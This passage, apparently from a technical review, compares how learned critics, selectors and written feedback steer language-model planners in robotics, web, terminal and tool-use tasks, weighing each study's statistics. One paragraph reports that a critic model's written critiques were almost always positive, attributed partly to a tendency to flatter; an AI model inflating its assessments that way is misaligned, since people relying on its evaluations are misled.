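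ReAd's joint version needs one query for each proposed team plan. Its sequential version needs at least one per robot, so a team of three needs at least three, but a rejection means replacing only one robot's action. Which version uses fewer queries depends on how often the planner gets a step wrong. The exact reduction in queries is hard to judge from the published averages because some are printed with standard deviations and others with standard errors.

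The counts also leave out the work that went into the critic. For the hardest sweeping task, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on about 1,400 recorded attempts. If a language model planned these at ten queries each, collecting them would take 14,000 queries. A method that saved ten queries per new attempt would have to run 1,400 times to make up for that. This could be worthwhile for a robot that sweeps the same floor every day, but not for a one-time task.

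### What else could explain the improvement?

Those 1,400 attempts also matter for the success rates, because RoCo and Reflexion had no comparable data. The experiments compare a planner that has a critic trained on the task with planners that have little or no experience of it, so they can't show that an advantage score is a particularly good way to use the data. One test would be to put the most successful recorded attempts in the planner's prompt, or train a small model to imitate them, and see whether either does as well.

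For Overcooked-AI, the critic learned from human games. Its scores therefore estimate how much better a step is than a human player's average choice, assuming humans also play the rest of the game. In the theory, the baseline policy μ is instead the planner itself. The human baseline may well be higher, if people play the game better than GPT-4-Turbo, but a planner that can't follow up a good move as a person would may gain less from it than the critic predicts.

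The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only an approximation to the gain, though the performance difference lemma covers the gain itself if the advantages are exact. The lemma doesn't depend on how the planner came up with a step, so it still applies when the planner has read about a rejection and no longer behaves like μ, which is the change ReAd is meant to produce.

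The lemma requires a threshold of at least zero and a critic that doesn't let bad steps through. With a threshold of −0.2, an accepted step can be 0.2 worse than μ's average choice. Without discounting, five such steps could turn a certain success into a certain failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's errors sometimes let bad plans pass. The guarantee is therefore a good reason to build a system like ReAd, but it doesn't show that a particular one works.

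### Later planners with a threshold

Zhang and colleagues published the paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest successor, *Discriminator-Guided Embodied Planning for LLM Agent* (Qian, Bai and colleagues, 2025), shares an author with it and uses almost the same loop, called DGAP. The planner receives its past actions with their scores, proposes a new action, and must revise it until the score passes a fixed threshold.

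This score instead estimates, from 0 to 10, how similar a proposed action is to what an expert would do. In the training data, expert actions get a 10, unrelated actions get a 0, and a small imitation model supplies further actions, which are labeled by how close they are in meaning to the expert's. Training needs no rewards or failed attempts, and 10 to 30 demonstrations per task were enough. The threshold was 5 on one benchmark and 6 on the other.

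Similarity to an expert action is a risky substitute for an advantage. "Open the drawer" is close in meaning to "open the sink cupboard", but opening the drawer doesn't help if the sponge is in the cupboard. The scoring model's only inputs are the task, the last ten actions and the proposal, so an observation can't affect the score unless the planner's actions already reflect it. Where there was no expert action to compare with, Qian and colleagues gave the imitation model's first guess a 10, whether or not it was right.

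DGAP's experiments answer one of the objections to ReAd's, because DGAP's main baseline, SwiftSage, also learned from demonstrations and had about twice as many. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator with 30 types of science task, DGAP scored 85.9 out of 100 with GPT-4, compared with 84.7 for SwiftSage. It was ahead on 17 types of task, behind on seven and level on six. With a weaker planner, Llama 3 70B, the scores were 83.0 and 76.4, and most of the difference came from the longest tasks, where DGAP scored 78.5 and SwiftSage 62.3. DGAP's benefit over a baseline that also has training data is therefore small when the planner is strong. This fits the idea that a critic has less to correct when the planner's first proposals are good.

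On VirtualHome, a household simulator, the differences were larger, though most of the other methods relied on prompting or search. DGAP with GPT-4 completed 72.2% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 52.3% for Tree Planner, the next best method. But only 73.7% of DGAP's plans could be carried out from start to finish, compared with 90.3% of Tree Planner's. Nearly all of DGAP's executable plans therefore reached the goal, and its main weakness was proposing actions that the environment didn't allow.

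A single advantage score doesn't distinguish an impossible step from one that is possible but unhelpful. A score of −0.11 could mean either, and the two call for different revisions. The planner may only need to do something else first to make an impossible step possible, such as opening a door, but it should drop an unhelpful one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues argue in *DDCG* that existing feedback confuses these cases. They give a frozen planner two critics, one that estimates whether a step is physically possible and one that estimates how useful it would be if so. They report that this significantly improved both the success rate and the share of executable plans on VirtualHome. The method returns to SayCan's practice of assessing separately whether a step can be done, except that the planner now receives both estimates and can revise its plan in response.

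Another way to give a reason is to use a second language model as the critic. Jia and colleagues describe a planner that is given the task of microwaving an egg on a plate and tries to put the plate into a closed microwave. The critic identifies the closed door as the problem and prompts the planner to revise its plan, and the planner adds the step of opening it. Success fell considerably when they removed this critic. The critic needs no recorded attempts, but its only information about the environment comes from the description and its general training. It can detect a closed door, but it could not have learned from failed attempts, as ReAd's critic could, that this particular robot tends to drop plates.

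## What is gained by scoring several candidate steps or futures?

ReAd carries out the first proposal that passes its threshold, even if the planner could have proposed something much better. The alternative, called best-of-N selection, is to generate N proposals, score each one and carry out the best. This needs no threshold and doesn't change the planner's weights, but the system has to generate and score N proposals at every step.

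### How much can selection improve one step?

In the kitchen example, μ proposes opening the sink cupboard with probability 0.1, so the chance that at least one of N independent proposals is to open it is 1 − 0.9ᴺ. A perfect selector chooses that step if it is among the proposals and otherwise chooses "find a sponge" if that is available. It chooses to reach for the missing sponge only if all N proposals are to do so.

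| Candidates | Chance that the cupboard is among them | Expected Q with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

With a perfect selector, each extra candidate adds no more than the one before. No selector can choose a step the planner didn't propose, and even with eight candidates, the cupboard is missing from them 43% of the time.

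If the selector picks at random, expected Q stays at 0.51 for any N, because every candidate is an independent draw from μ. Sampling several candidates does harm when the selector is consistently wrong, for instance if it overrates "pick up the sponge". By the performance difference lemma, the planner improves as long as the selected steps have a positive advantage on average.

### Trained critics for websites and tools

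Biré and colleagues used this method, which they call Best-of-Q, for agents that operate live websites. A frozen vision-language model proposes three actions, a small critic with about 11 million parameters estimates Q for each, and the agent carries out the action with the highest estimate. On 590 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 82.4% to 88.8%. The gain was larger for a weak planner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rose from 38.8% to 55.7%, close to the 59.2% of a specialised model fine-tuned from the same base on far more data.

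The planner writes the three candidates as a list in answer to one prompt, rather than drawing them independently, so they tend to differ from each other. In the kitchen, a list of three would probably include the cupboard, although μ rarely chooses it. But a list can also include bad options, so choosing at random is no longer harmless. Random choice among GPT-4.1's proposals lowered its success rate, as described earlier, and lengthened successful attempts from an average of 7.0 steps to 11.3.

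The 7-billion-parameter planner did slightly worse with five or eight candidates than with three, and with eight it needed noticeably more steps. Biré and colleagues suggest that the planner fills a long list of candidates with placeholder actions, such as refreshing the page, and that the critic can't judge candidates unlike those in its training data.

They also studied a flight-search task that this planner always failed, using a successful attempt by GPT-4.1 to define the right action at each step. The right action was missing from the candidates at about half of the steps, and they conclude that the planner's proposals are the main bottleneck. But when the right action was among the candidates, the critic chose it only about 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from picking one of three at random. This is a single task, and other routes might have worked, but the results don't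 support treating the planner as the main bottleneck.

The same problem arises when a model chooses between software tools. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined points where recorded attempts reached the same situation and then used different tools. At 49% of these points, the tool that the model ranked higher had led to success less often than an alternative. If there were usually two tools to compare, following the model's preference was about as good as choosing at random.

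The agent samples three tool calls. For each one, the critic estimates the chance of eventual success and gives a confidence in that estimate. The agent multiplies the two numbers and carries out the call with the highest product. In one example, a user wants help with unfinished course quizzes. The agent has found a quiz but must start an attempt before it can read the questions.

| Candidate call | Estimated chance of success | Confidence | Score |
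|---|---|---|---|
| Start a quiz attempt | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Get the quiz | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| List the questions | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Without the critic, the agent tried to list the questions straight away, and the later steps failed because no attempt was open.

Multiplying each call's estimate by its confidence makes the agent cautious. A call with an estimate of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below one with an estimate of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95, which scores 0.475. This gives some protection against overrated steps, but it treats uncertainty about a call as evidence that the call will fail.

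Li and colleagues train the critic on real attempts, a language model's guesses about how alternatives would turn out, and data from a synthetic simulator. The simulator gives each tool a random chance of success and each transition between tools a random reliability. The chances of success centre on nearly the same value for every tool, so they contain no information about which tools work. The reliabilities centre on how often agents made each transition in the logs, so the synthetic data mostly teaches the critic that common sequences are good. Yet removing this data hurt more than removing either of the other sources, reducing average success from 49.7% to 38.6%. Much of the critic's useful knowledge may be which call usually follows which, and this would be enough for the quiz.

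The 49.7% success rate is an average over three benchmarks and two small planners. The same planners averaged 23.8% after imitation training alone. Selection explains only part of the difference, because Li and colleagues also trained the planners on the critic's scores. When the system sampled one candidate per step instead of three, success fell to 42.8%, so having alternatives to compare added about seven percentage points. The scoring was also lenient, since GPT-4o judged the attempts and partial completions counted. Time per task rose modestly, from 3.1 to 4.8 seconds.

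### Can a stronger model replace the trained critic?

Training a critic takes thousands of attempts, but a general-purpose language model can compare candidates without that training. Bhandari and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They built on Zainullina and colleagues (2025), who trained a critic on a software agent's own attempts and used it to choose the next action. In Bhandari and colleagues' version, the planner samples several commands, and a more capable model, the selector, reads the task, the history and the candidates and picks one. The table gives success rates averaged over two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

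| Planner | One candidate | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

These gains range from 3.4 to 7.7 points, slightly below the 5–10% in the paper's abstract. Results with two candidates were very similar to the baseline, which need not indicate a threshold effect. For a single decision and a perfect selector, adding a second candidate gives at least a third of the gain from adding a second, third and fourth. If roughly the same held for whole tasks, the expected gain from two candidates would be about 1.6 points, which is too small to detect on 89 tasks.

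The selectors tended to pick commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only inspected something, and long commands that chained several operations over shorter ones. They also filtered out malformed calls. Attempts became about 40% shorter with four candidates and 50% shorter with eight. With K2-Horizon as the planner, the improvement came from attempts that would otherwise have filled the model's context window or ended in an error, while the share that ended in a wrong answer hardly changed. With the weaker Qwen planner, wrong answers fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6% with eight candidates.

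Attempts that selected among candidates used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary attempts, even though they were shorter. For K2-Horizon, going from four candidates to eight increased token use by more than half but did not improve results.

A more basic objection to consulting a stronger model as the selector at every turn is that it should probably just do the task itself. By the paper's figures, Kimi-K3 alone solves about 88% of these tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at least 82%, which is better than either planner did with their help. The selectors also wrote 67,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt, while the planners normally write 50,000 to 72,000. Bhandari and colleagues describe the set-up as "more of a thought experiment", but it does show that the weaker planners often propose better commands than the ones they would have carried out.

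### How much of the gain comes from the selector's ability?

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) answer this more directly in *Mid-Harness*, because they kept the planner fixed and changed only the selector. The planner, TMAX-9B, is a 9-billion-parameter model for terminal tasks, and it proposed eight commands at each step. They used the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark, with three runs per task.

| Selector | Success rate |
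|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, choosing from the whole list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from the whole list | 68.0% |

The second and last rows use the same planner, number of candidates and format. Replacing TMAX-9B with GPT-5.6 Sol as the selector raised the gain from 1 point to 18 points, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the selector's ability.

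One explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol partly solves the task through the smaller model. Choosing one of eight commands conveys up to three bits of information, or up to about 100 bits over 34 turns. Another explanation is that the smaller model can already do these tasks, but unreliably, and a good selector may have turned its occasional successes into regular ones. This has some support, since TMAX-9B solved 69.4% of the tasks at least once in three runs without a selector. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

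The way candidates are compared also affects the amount of computation. Choosing from a list of eight candidates takes one call to the selector, while comparing every pair takes 28. TMAX-9B wrote about 600 tokens per run when it chose from lists and 125,700 when it compared pairs. Kang and colleagues then had the model answer with a single token instead of reasoning first. This reduced computation and slightly improved accuracy at 9 billion parameters, but it lowered accuracy for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

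Training the selector on a stronger model's comparisons recovered only a little of the gap. The trained selector picked the same command as GPT-5.6 Sol in 58% of situations, up from 39% before training. Most of the remaining clear mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The gains also didn't transfer to Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the trained selector reached 26.6% and the untrained one 27.3%.

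Mistakes about a command's effects are the kind that experience of outcomes ought to correct, which is the main argument for a trained critic. Neither terminal study tested a critic that had learned from successes and failures, but Biré and colleagues did compare theirs with general-purpose models on the web tasks:

| Who chooses among three candidates | Qwen2.5-VL-7B as planner | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as planner |
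|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Trained critic | 55.7% | 76.6% |

Without selection, the two planners scored 38.8% and 69.1%. As a selector, the small critic did at least as well as GPT-4.1 and cost less per task. Using the smallest model as the selector slightly lowered the larger planner's score, as one might expect when the selector is weaker than the planner. GPT-4.1 is old, and a current model would probably choose better. A trained critic therefore makes most sense for an agent that does similar tasks so many times that calling a strong model at every step would cost more than collecting the training data.

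### Imitating reinforcement learning without the weights

Always taking the highest score puts a lot of trust in the critic. A softer rule chooses among the N candidates at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(Qᵢ/β) / Σ exp(Qⱼ/β)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Because the candidates come from μ, likely steps appear more often, and as N grows the chosen step follows the distribution μ exp(Q/β)/Z. This is the formula for the best policy that stays close to μ. A developer can therefore approximate the result of reinforcement learning on a closed model by sampling from it and scoring the samples, with no access to its weights or its probabilities.

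The approximation is rough when N is small. With β = 0.2, the exact policy has an expected Q of 0.69 in the kitchen. Drawing four candidates and choosing one by softmax gives about 0.60, because the four usually don't include the cupboard. Matching a planner trained over the whole task would also require Q*, the value behind the progress advantage, whereas a critic fitted to μ's own attempts supports only one round of improvement.

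### Scoring an imagined future

A system can also predict what each candidate step would lead to and judge that result, instead of judging the step from the present state. One way is to have a language model describe the likely result of each candidate, but this is slow. When Li and colleagues tested such a method, WebDreamer, it took 11.9 seconds per task, more than twice as long as their trained critic, and succeeded less often.

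Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, use pictures. Their robot does household jobs that last up to 12 minutes, and a high-level model repeatedly decides on the next step, such as adding a topping to a cup of tea. One decision goes as follows:

1. The planner reads the instruction, the camera images, the previous step and a written memory of progress. It updates the memory and proposes a step.
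2. If the planner gave its words high enough probabilities, the robot carries out the proposal. If not, the search begins.
3. The planner samples several candidate steps. For each one, a world model, which is an image generator trained on robot recordings, draws what the head camera would show once the step was finished.
4. A value model looks at the instruction, the candidate and the imagined picture, and picks one of five grades from clearly wrong to clearly correct. These correspond to scores from 0.05 to 0.95.
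5. The system keeps the best few candidates and repeats the process from their imagined pictures, adding up the scores along each path.
6. A final model reads the surviving paths and writes the next step, which may differ from all of the candidates.

A search that considers three candidates per state, keeps two paths and looks two steps ahead generates nine images. The robot then carries out one step, and the next real camera image replaces the generated ones.

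The method suits steps with visible results. If the robot picks up the wrong cup, the picture will show it holding the wrong cup. The method is much less suited to finding the hidden sponge, because the world model has no information about what is inside the sink cupboard and has to draw something plausible. If it draws a sponge, the value model will rate opening the cupboard highly, but if it draws cleaning bottles, the value model may not. The true Q is an average over everything that might be in the cupboard, while one picture shows only one possibility.

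Cai and colleagues trained the value model by comparing proposals with the next step in a demonstration, so its grades reflect agreement with the demonstrator, as DGAP's scores do, and don't estimate Q in the usual sense. Two steps that would work equally well could get different grades.

The search reportedly made the high-level model better at predicting the correct next step. The evidence from a complete task is weaker. When the task was making milk tea, success rose from five runs in ten without the search to seven in ten with it. A gap of at least two runs would arise by chance about 65% of the time if the search made no difference. The failures without the search also came from attaching the lid or inserting the straw. These are motor-control problems, and it isn't obvious how choosing better steps would solve them.

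### Why values added little to a full search

With an accurate simulator, a system can try out whole sequences of actions before the robot moves. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of simulated futures, spending more time on branches that look promising or that it has rarely visited. V-VLAPS, the method of Ren and colleagues, adds a learned value function to this search. A robot model called Octo proposes short sequences of movements, the simulator carries them out, and a small network trained on the returns from Octo's own attempts scores each resulting state.

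Searching for up to ten minutes per attempt raised Octo's average success rate on five sets of simulated tasks from 60.2% to 87.4%. The average after search was the same with and without the value function.

On three of the hardest tasks, V-VLAPS failed 15 times, and in 13 of those failures the search used its whole ten minutes before the robot made its first move. At that point, every candidate was still far from the goal. Octo seldom succeeded from such states, and the discount shrank the value of any future success, so the network's estimates all fell between −0.01 and 0.02. The search adds each estimate to a bonus based on Octo's preferences and the number of visits. By the published formula, a candidate with a prior probability of 0.1 has a bonus of 0.05 after one visit, which is larger than the full range of the estimates. The estimates therefore had almost no influence on which branch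 the search explored.

With 30 minutes per attempt, the search could get far enough to reach states where some branches were clearly closer to success than others. Success rose to 91.6% with the value function and 88.4% without it. Ren and colleagues found the largest difference on the object-handling tasks, at 93% compared with 87%. The overall gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. Results for single tasks were very noisy. On one task, the search without values solved eight of ten cases in ten minutes but only six in 30 minutes.

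This is an awkward result for learned values, since guidance would be most useful at the start of a long task. Any critic trained on a planner that rarely succeeds would have the same flatness. A critic that learned from the search's own successes might separate the early branches better, and Ren and colleagues suggest this as the next step. The experiment also gave the search a simulator identical to the robot's test environment, and a system that can simulate an attempt through to success has less need to estimate whether it will succeed.

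### When the environment cannot be rewound

Tree search has to return to an earlier state and try something else. This is easy in a simulator or a puzzle, and the searches guided by AgentPRM and QLASS relied on it. An agent can't return to the earlier state once it has sent an email or placed an order, and neither can a robot once it has cracked an egg. A live website may also have changed by the time the agent goes back.

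Going back a few steps might not be enough, because the damaging choice often comes well before anything visibly goes wrong. Li and colleagues found that 95% of failed tool-use attempts were still unrecoverable after the agent went back one step, and 76% were still unrecoverable after it went back four.

Another approach is to run several complete attempts and keep the best. This avoids rewinding but requires a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent on someone's own computer has no such copies, because the user's machine is the environment. Best-of-N selection for single steps still works there, since the agent carries out only one of the candidates.

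Where copies are available, selecting steps within each attempt combines well with choosing among complete attempts. With TMAX-9B, Kang and colleagues got a success rate of 57.1% by choosing among five complete attempts. A single attempt with their trained step selector had the same success rate at about a third of the cost. Using the step selector in each of three attempts and then choosing the best attempt gave 66.3%, whereas choosing among seven attempts without the selector gave 59.2% and cost more.

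A system can also reserve the extra computation for a few important steps, as Bhandari and colleagues propose and τ0-VLA already does, but those steps are hard to recognise. τ0-VLA searches when the planner's wording is uncertain, yet a planner can assign high probability to a command that deletes the wrong folder. If an agent can't undo a step, that may be a better reason to compare alternatives than the planner's uncertainty.

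## Does a planner make better use of numbers or of words?

Best-of-N selection applies the critic's scores outside the planner, so it works even if the planner can't interpret them. A planner that revises its own proposals must interpret the feedback, and a score of −0.11 gives it little guidance. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders methods of training on language feedback by how much they compress it, from full written critiques to a single number. Feedback that a planner reads before acting can vary in the same way.

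### Putting odds on named outcomes

Hong and colleagues built a system that combines the two, called Planning with a Natural Language Critic (PNLC). The planner is a frozen GPT-4. At each turn it writes a thought, which is a short description of its strategy, and the system then does the following:

1. A language model summarises the interaction so far and names two good and two bad outcomes that could follow from the thought.
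2. A small network estimates the chance of each outcome from embeddings of the summary, the thought and the outcome.
3. The planner reads the four outcomes with their estimates, considers what might go wrong, and revises the thought if it expects to fail.

In one test, the planner tries to persuade a simulated donor to give to a children's charity. The donor has just called donations a waste of money, and the planner's initial plan is to talk about the charity's accomplishments. The network estimates a 0.11 probability that the donor will want to learn more and a 0.58 probability that the donor will remain unconvinced and give nothing. The planner's revised plan is to address the donor's scepticism with financial reports and third-party endorsements.

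A single number showing a low chance of a donation might also have prompted a revision, but it wouldn't have identified scepticism as the problem. The donor had more or less expressed that scepticism already, though, so a better planner might not have needed the hint. In the kitchen, the planner might propose "pick up the sponge" and receive a warning that the gripper will probably close on nothing. But the network only estimates how likely the outcomes it is given are, so this works only if the language model suggests a missing sponge as a possibility. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's intuition in this way would be risky in a specialised field such as medical diagnosis.

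### How the network learns the odds

The network is a goal-conditioned critic, which estimates the chance of reaching a particular future state g. Hong and colleagues train it with implicit Q-learning, adding the goal to every value:

loss for Q = ( r(s,g) + γV(s′,g) − Q(s,a,g) )²

Here a is the thought, and r(s,g) is 1 if s is the goal and 0 otherwise. V also takes the goal as an input and has the same expectile loss as before. Setting τ to 0.8 moves V towards the Q-values of the better of the recorded thoughts. Because the goal is an input, a single network can score any outcome that a language model can describe.

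"Better" here means better at reaching g, so when g is a bad outcome, the estimates are too high for a planner that is trying to avoid it. Suppose that on the next turn the planner can choose between a thought that loses the donor 80% of the time and one that loses the donor 20% of the time, and that the recordings contain both equally often. The average chance of losing the donor is 0.5, but with τ = 0.8 the learned value is 0.68, as if the planner favoured the worse thought, whereas a sensible planner would favour the other one. The 0.11 and the 0.58 in the example therefore assume different behaviour afterwards.

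The choice of training goals is another reason to doubt that the network's estimates are probabilities. The paper describes each goal as a random later state from the same attempt. If this is literally true, the network saw only outcomes that happened, so it could learn how soon they happen but not how often. A working version presumably needs some goals that the attempt never reached. The experiments measured task success and did not check whether outcomes with an estimate of 0.58 occur 58% of the time, so the estimates are safer to treat as rough scores.

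### What the named outcomes added

Hong and colleagues tested PNLC on WebShop, a persuasion task with a maximum donation of $2, and Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In Avalon, the planner played Merlin, who knows which players are evil and must help the good side without revealing that he knows. The critic's training data came from weaker agents. In the recorded persuasion conversations, for example, the average donation was only $0.21.

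| Method | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Mean donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons before each action, no critic) | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| PNLC with a single score instead of outcomes | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| PNLC choosing among five thoughts instead of revising one | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| PNLC | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

Each figure comes from 100 test runs. The differences between PNLC and the single-score version are about three standard errors on both WebShop and Avalon, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions learned from the same recordings, so this comparison is fairer than the one between ReAd and its baselines.

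The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. Agent Q, which combines training with tree search, matched PNLC's 48% on WebShop but took 46 seconds per decision, compared with about 5 for PNLC. Agent Q also used a much weaker model, Mixtral-7B, because it has to change the model's weights, so its search may contribute more than one would infer from the equal scores. ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method trained on the same data as PNLC, reached 32% with GPT-2, which is so much weaker than GPT-4 that the comparison is almost useless for judging the methods. Hong and colleagues concede that the unequal models are a limitation.

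The single score may have failed to help because the planner couldn't use a good score, or because the score was poor. The experiments can't show which, because the critic never made the decision. Even when PNLC had five thoughts to choose from, the planner made the choice. If the system had carried out the highest-scoring thought and succeeded more often, that would have shown that the score was good and the planner failed to use it. Biré and colleagues' web agent worked this way, and its single scores helped considerably.

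### Why did single scores seem to help in ReAd?

ReAd also returned single scores to a frozen planner, and its refinement loop seemed to help. This conflicts only weakly with PNLC's result, because ReAd's gain was only two successes in ten runs. PNLC's single-score version matched ReAct on WebShop, but 100 runs each are too few to rule out a gain of about 12 percentage points. ReAd's recovery after the sandwich task restarted is better evidence that its scores mattered.

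If the difference is real, the number of legal steps could explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues gave each robot a finite set of high-level actions and allowed up to 15 rounds of re-planning per time step on most tasks. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, two of which would pass the threshold. A planner that ignored the scores and tried a different action after each rejection would need 3.7 tries on average and at most nine. ReAd can therefore succeed with a planner that uses only the fact that its proposal was rejected. In PNLC, a thought in a conversation could be almost any sentence and only one revision was allowed, so the planner had to make good use of the feedback the first time.

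The scores also meant different things. ReAd's advantages compared each step with the planner's usual choice, while PNLC's single score was the chance of completing the task. A score of 0.4 could mean a poor thought in an easy conversation or an excellent thought in a nearly hopeless one. The planner can't tell which without knowing V, or at least seeing scores for alternatives.

The prompts differed too. ReAd prompted the planner for the action with the highest advantage and enforced a threshold. PNLC left the planner to decide whether the thought would succeed and had no threshold, so the planner could keep a bad thought or replace a good one with a worse one.

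Finally, ReAd's critic may have been more accurate than PNLC's. In the sweeping task, it learned from a reward of 1 for each correct cube the robots swept up, which gives much more frequent feedback than a single result at the end. Its inputs also described a small simulated scene, whereas PNLC's critic judged strategies from embeddings of summarised conversations, which may have omitted what distinguished good strategies from bad ones.

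I think the number of legal steps and the threshold matter most, because either could make ReAd work even if the planner can't interpret the scores.

### Values written as text

In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the number with a language value function, a written account of what is likely to happen from a state, or after a step, and why. They argue that an explanation lets the planner work out what a better step would be, whereas with a number it has to wait until it happens to sample one.

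Feng and colleagues have a language model carry out temporal-difference learning in words, using summaries instead of sums and averages. If the robot opens the sink cupboard and sees a sponge, one prompt combines a description of this event with the written evaluation of the new state, which might note that the sponge is within reach but slippery. Another prompt summarises several such accounts into one evaluation of opening the cupboard. A smaller model then learns to write these summaries through ordinary training on text.

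A verbal summary of past results is a weak substitute for an average, because a step that works four times in ten and one that works six times in ten could both be described as "sometimes works". Words are more useful for recording why a step failed than how often it failed.

The experiments show that written values also need evidence from the environment. In two mazes, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose moves with different kinds of help:

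| Help given to the planner | Average reward, first maze | Average reward, second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | −27.3 | −27.1 |
| Written values from a prompt alone | −18.3 | −33.6 |
| Written values based on eight simulated three-step futures | −11.2 | −12.2 |

Values from a prompt alone helped in the first maze and apparently hurt in the second, though that result was very noisy. Simulated futures helped in both. In Breakthrough, a board game that few language models know well, prompted models judged which side was ahead with at most 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on written evaluations exceeded 85%. The comparison models had no such training, so this shows the benefit of training a critic but not of having it write words. A network trained to output win probabilities from the same positions might have done as well.

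### Training a planner to follow written criticism

Reading several complete attempts before writing each evaluation becomes impractical when attempts are long. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with PNLC (Joey Hong and Sergey Levine), avoids this by training a model to predict a short summary of the future. NLAC takes a single recorded step, has the model summarise what will probably follow from the next state, and merges the two into one description that emphasises nearer events. The model learns to predict this description from the original state and step. This is temporal-difference learning in words, and it can use old recordings because it needs only one step at a time.

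The same language model then reads a predicted future, writes a critique of the proposed step, and revises the step. Finally, it trains on the revised step so that it is more likely to propose similar steps without a critique.

In one example from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a customer wants to make a couple of exchanges, and the planner proposes to submit the first. The critique predicts that this will succeed but a second exchange will fail, because the rules allow only one change to the order. The planner instead asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. A low score could have shown that the original step was bad, but the planner would have had to find the rule itself.

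NLAC did better than standard reinforcement learning on most of the interactive tasks. In the table, PPO and GRPO are standard methods that train on numerical rewards, and NLRL is Feng and colleagues' method.

| Model and method | 20 Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLRL | 25.8% | 25% | 16% |
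| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B, NLRL | 31.8% | 44% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

The paper reports a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on 20 Questions and retail service. That roughly matches the smaller model's result on retail tasks, but the larger model's gain over PPO was only 8%, or four percentage points. On difficult mathematics problems, which take a single step, NLAC had no clear lead.

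NLRL's results on customer service were weak because its critiques were almost always positive. Hong, Liu and colleagues, who found this bias, suggest that the model saw too few attempts and had a general tendency to flatter. Inflation does more damage to verbal critiques than to numerical scores. If every score is 0.3 too high, the best step still has the highest score, but if every critique calls the step a good one, the planner may no longer be able to rank the steps.

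On retail service, written critiques seem to have been much more useful for producing a new step than for choosing among existing ones. A variant that sampled four steps and trained on the one with the most positive critique, without revising any, scored 29% with the smaller model and 51% with the larger one, slightly below PPO in both cases. On 20 Questions, though, this variant did nearly as well as the full method.

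*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses words to revise steps. Its method, GOLF, rewrites failed responses using outside critiques and comparisons between attempts, then trains on the rewritten responses. It was about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on numerical rewards alone.

Hong, Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a fully trained written critic ranks steps in the same order as the true Q, so text can keep the information that a number would carry. The proof doesn't show that the text adds anything useful, and none of the comparisons tested the same revision process with a numerical critic, as PNLC's single-score version did.

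### Can a model represent the better step and still choose another?

A planner might ignore a score because it can't interpret numbers, or because it has trouble acting on values in general. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for values inside three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between layers), to predict which available step was better.

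In the first test, the models moved through a 5 × 5 grid and could see only the neighbouring cells. The target was the shortest remaining distance to the goal, given the cells revealed so far. The model chose a worse move while the readout identified the best one in 34% to 58% of all decisions, depending on the model. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of decisions.

The second test used product clicks in WebShop. Luo and colleagues estimated each click's value by running 40 continuations from it with the same model. The readout was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of decisions, while the reverse was true in 8% to 13%. The models' choices were right only 49% to 55% of the time, about as often as a random choice between two products.

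Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. The readouts were trained on correct labels, which came from 1,200 maps in the grid, and the hidden states also encoded the map. The readout may therefore have done part of the evaluation itself, so the gap doesn't prove that the models had already computed the right answer. The readout did rank moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

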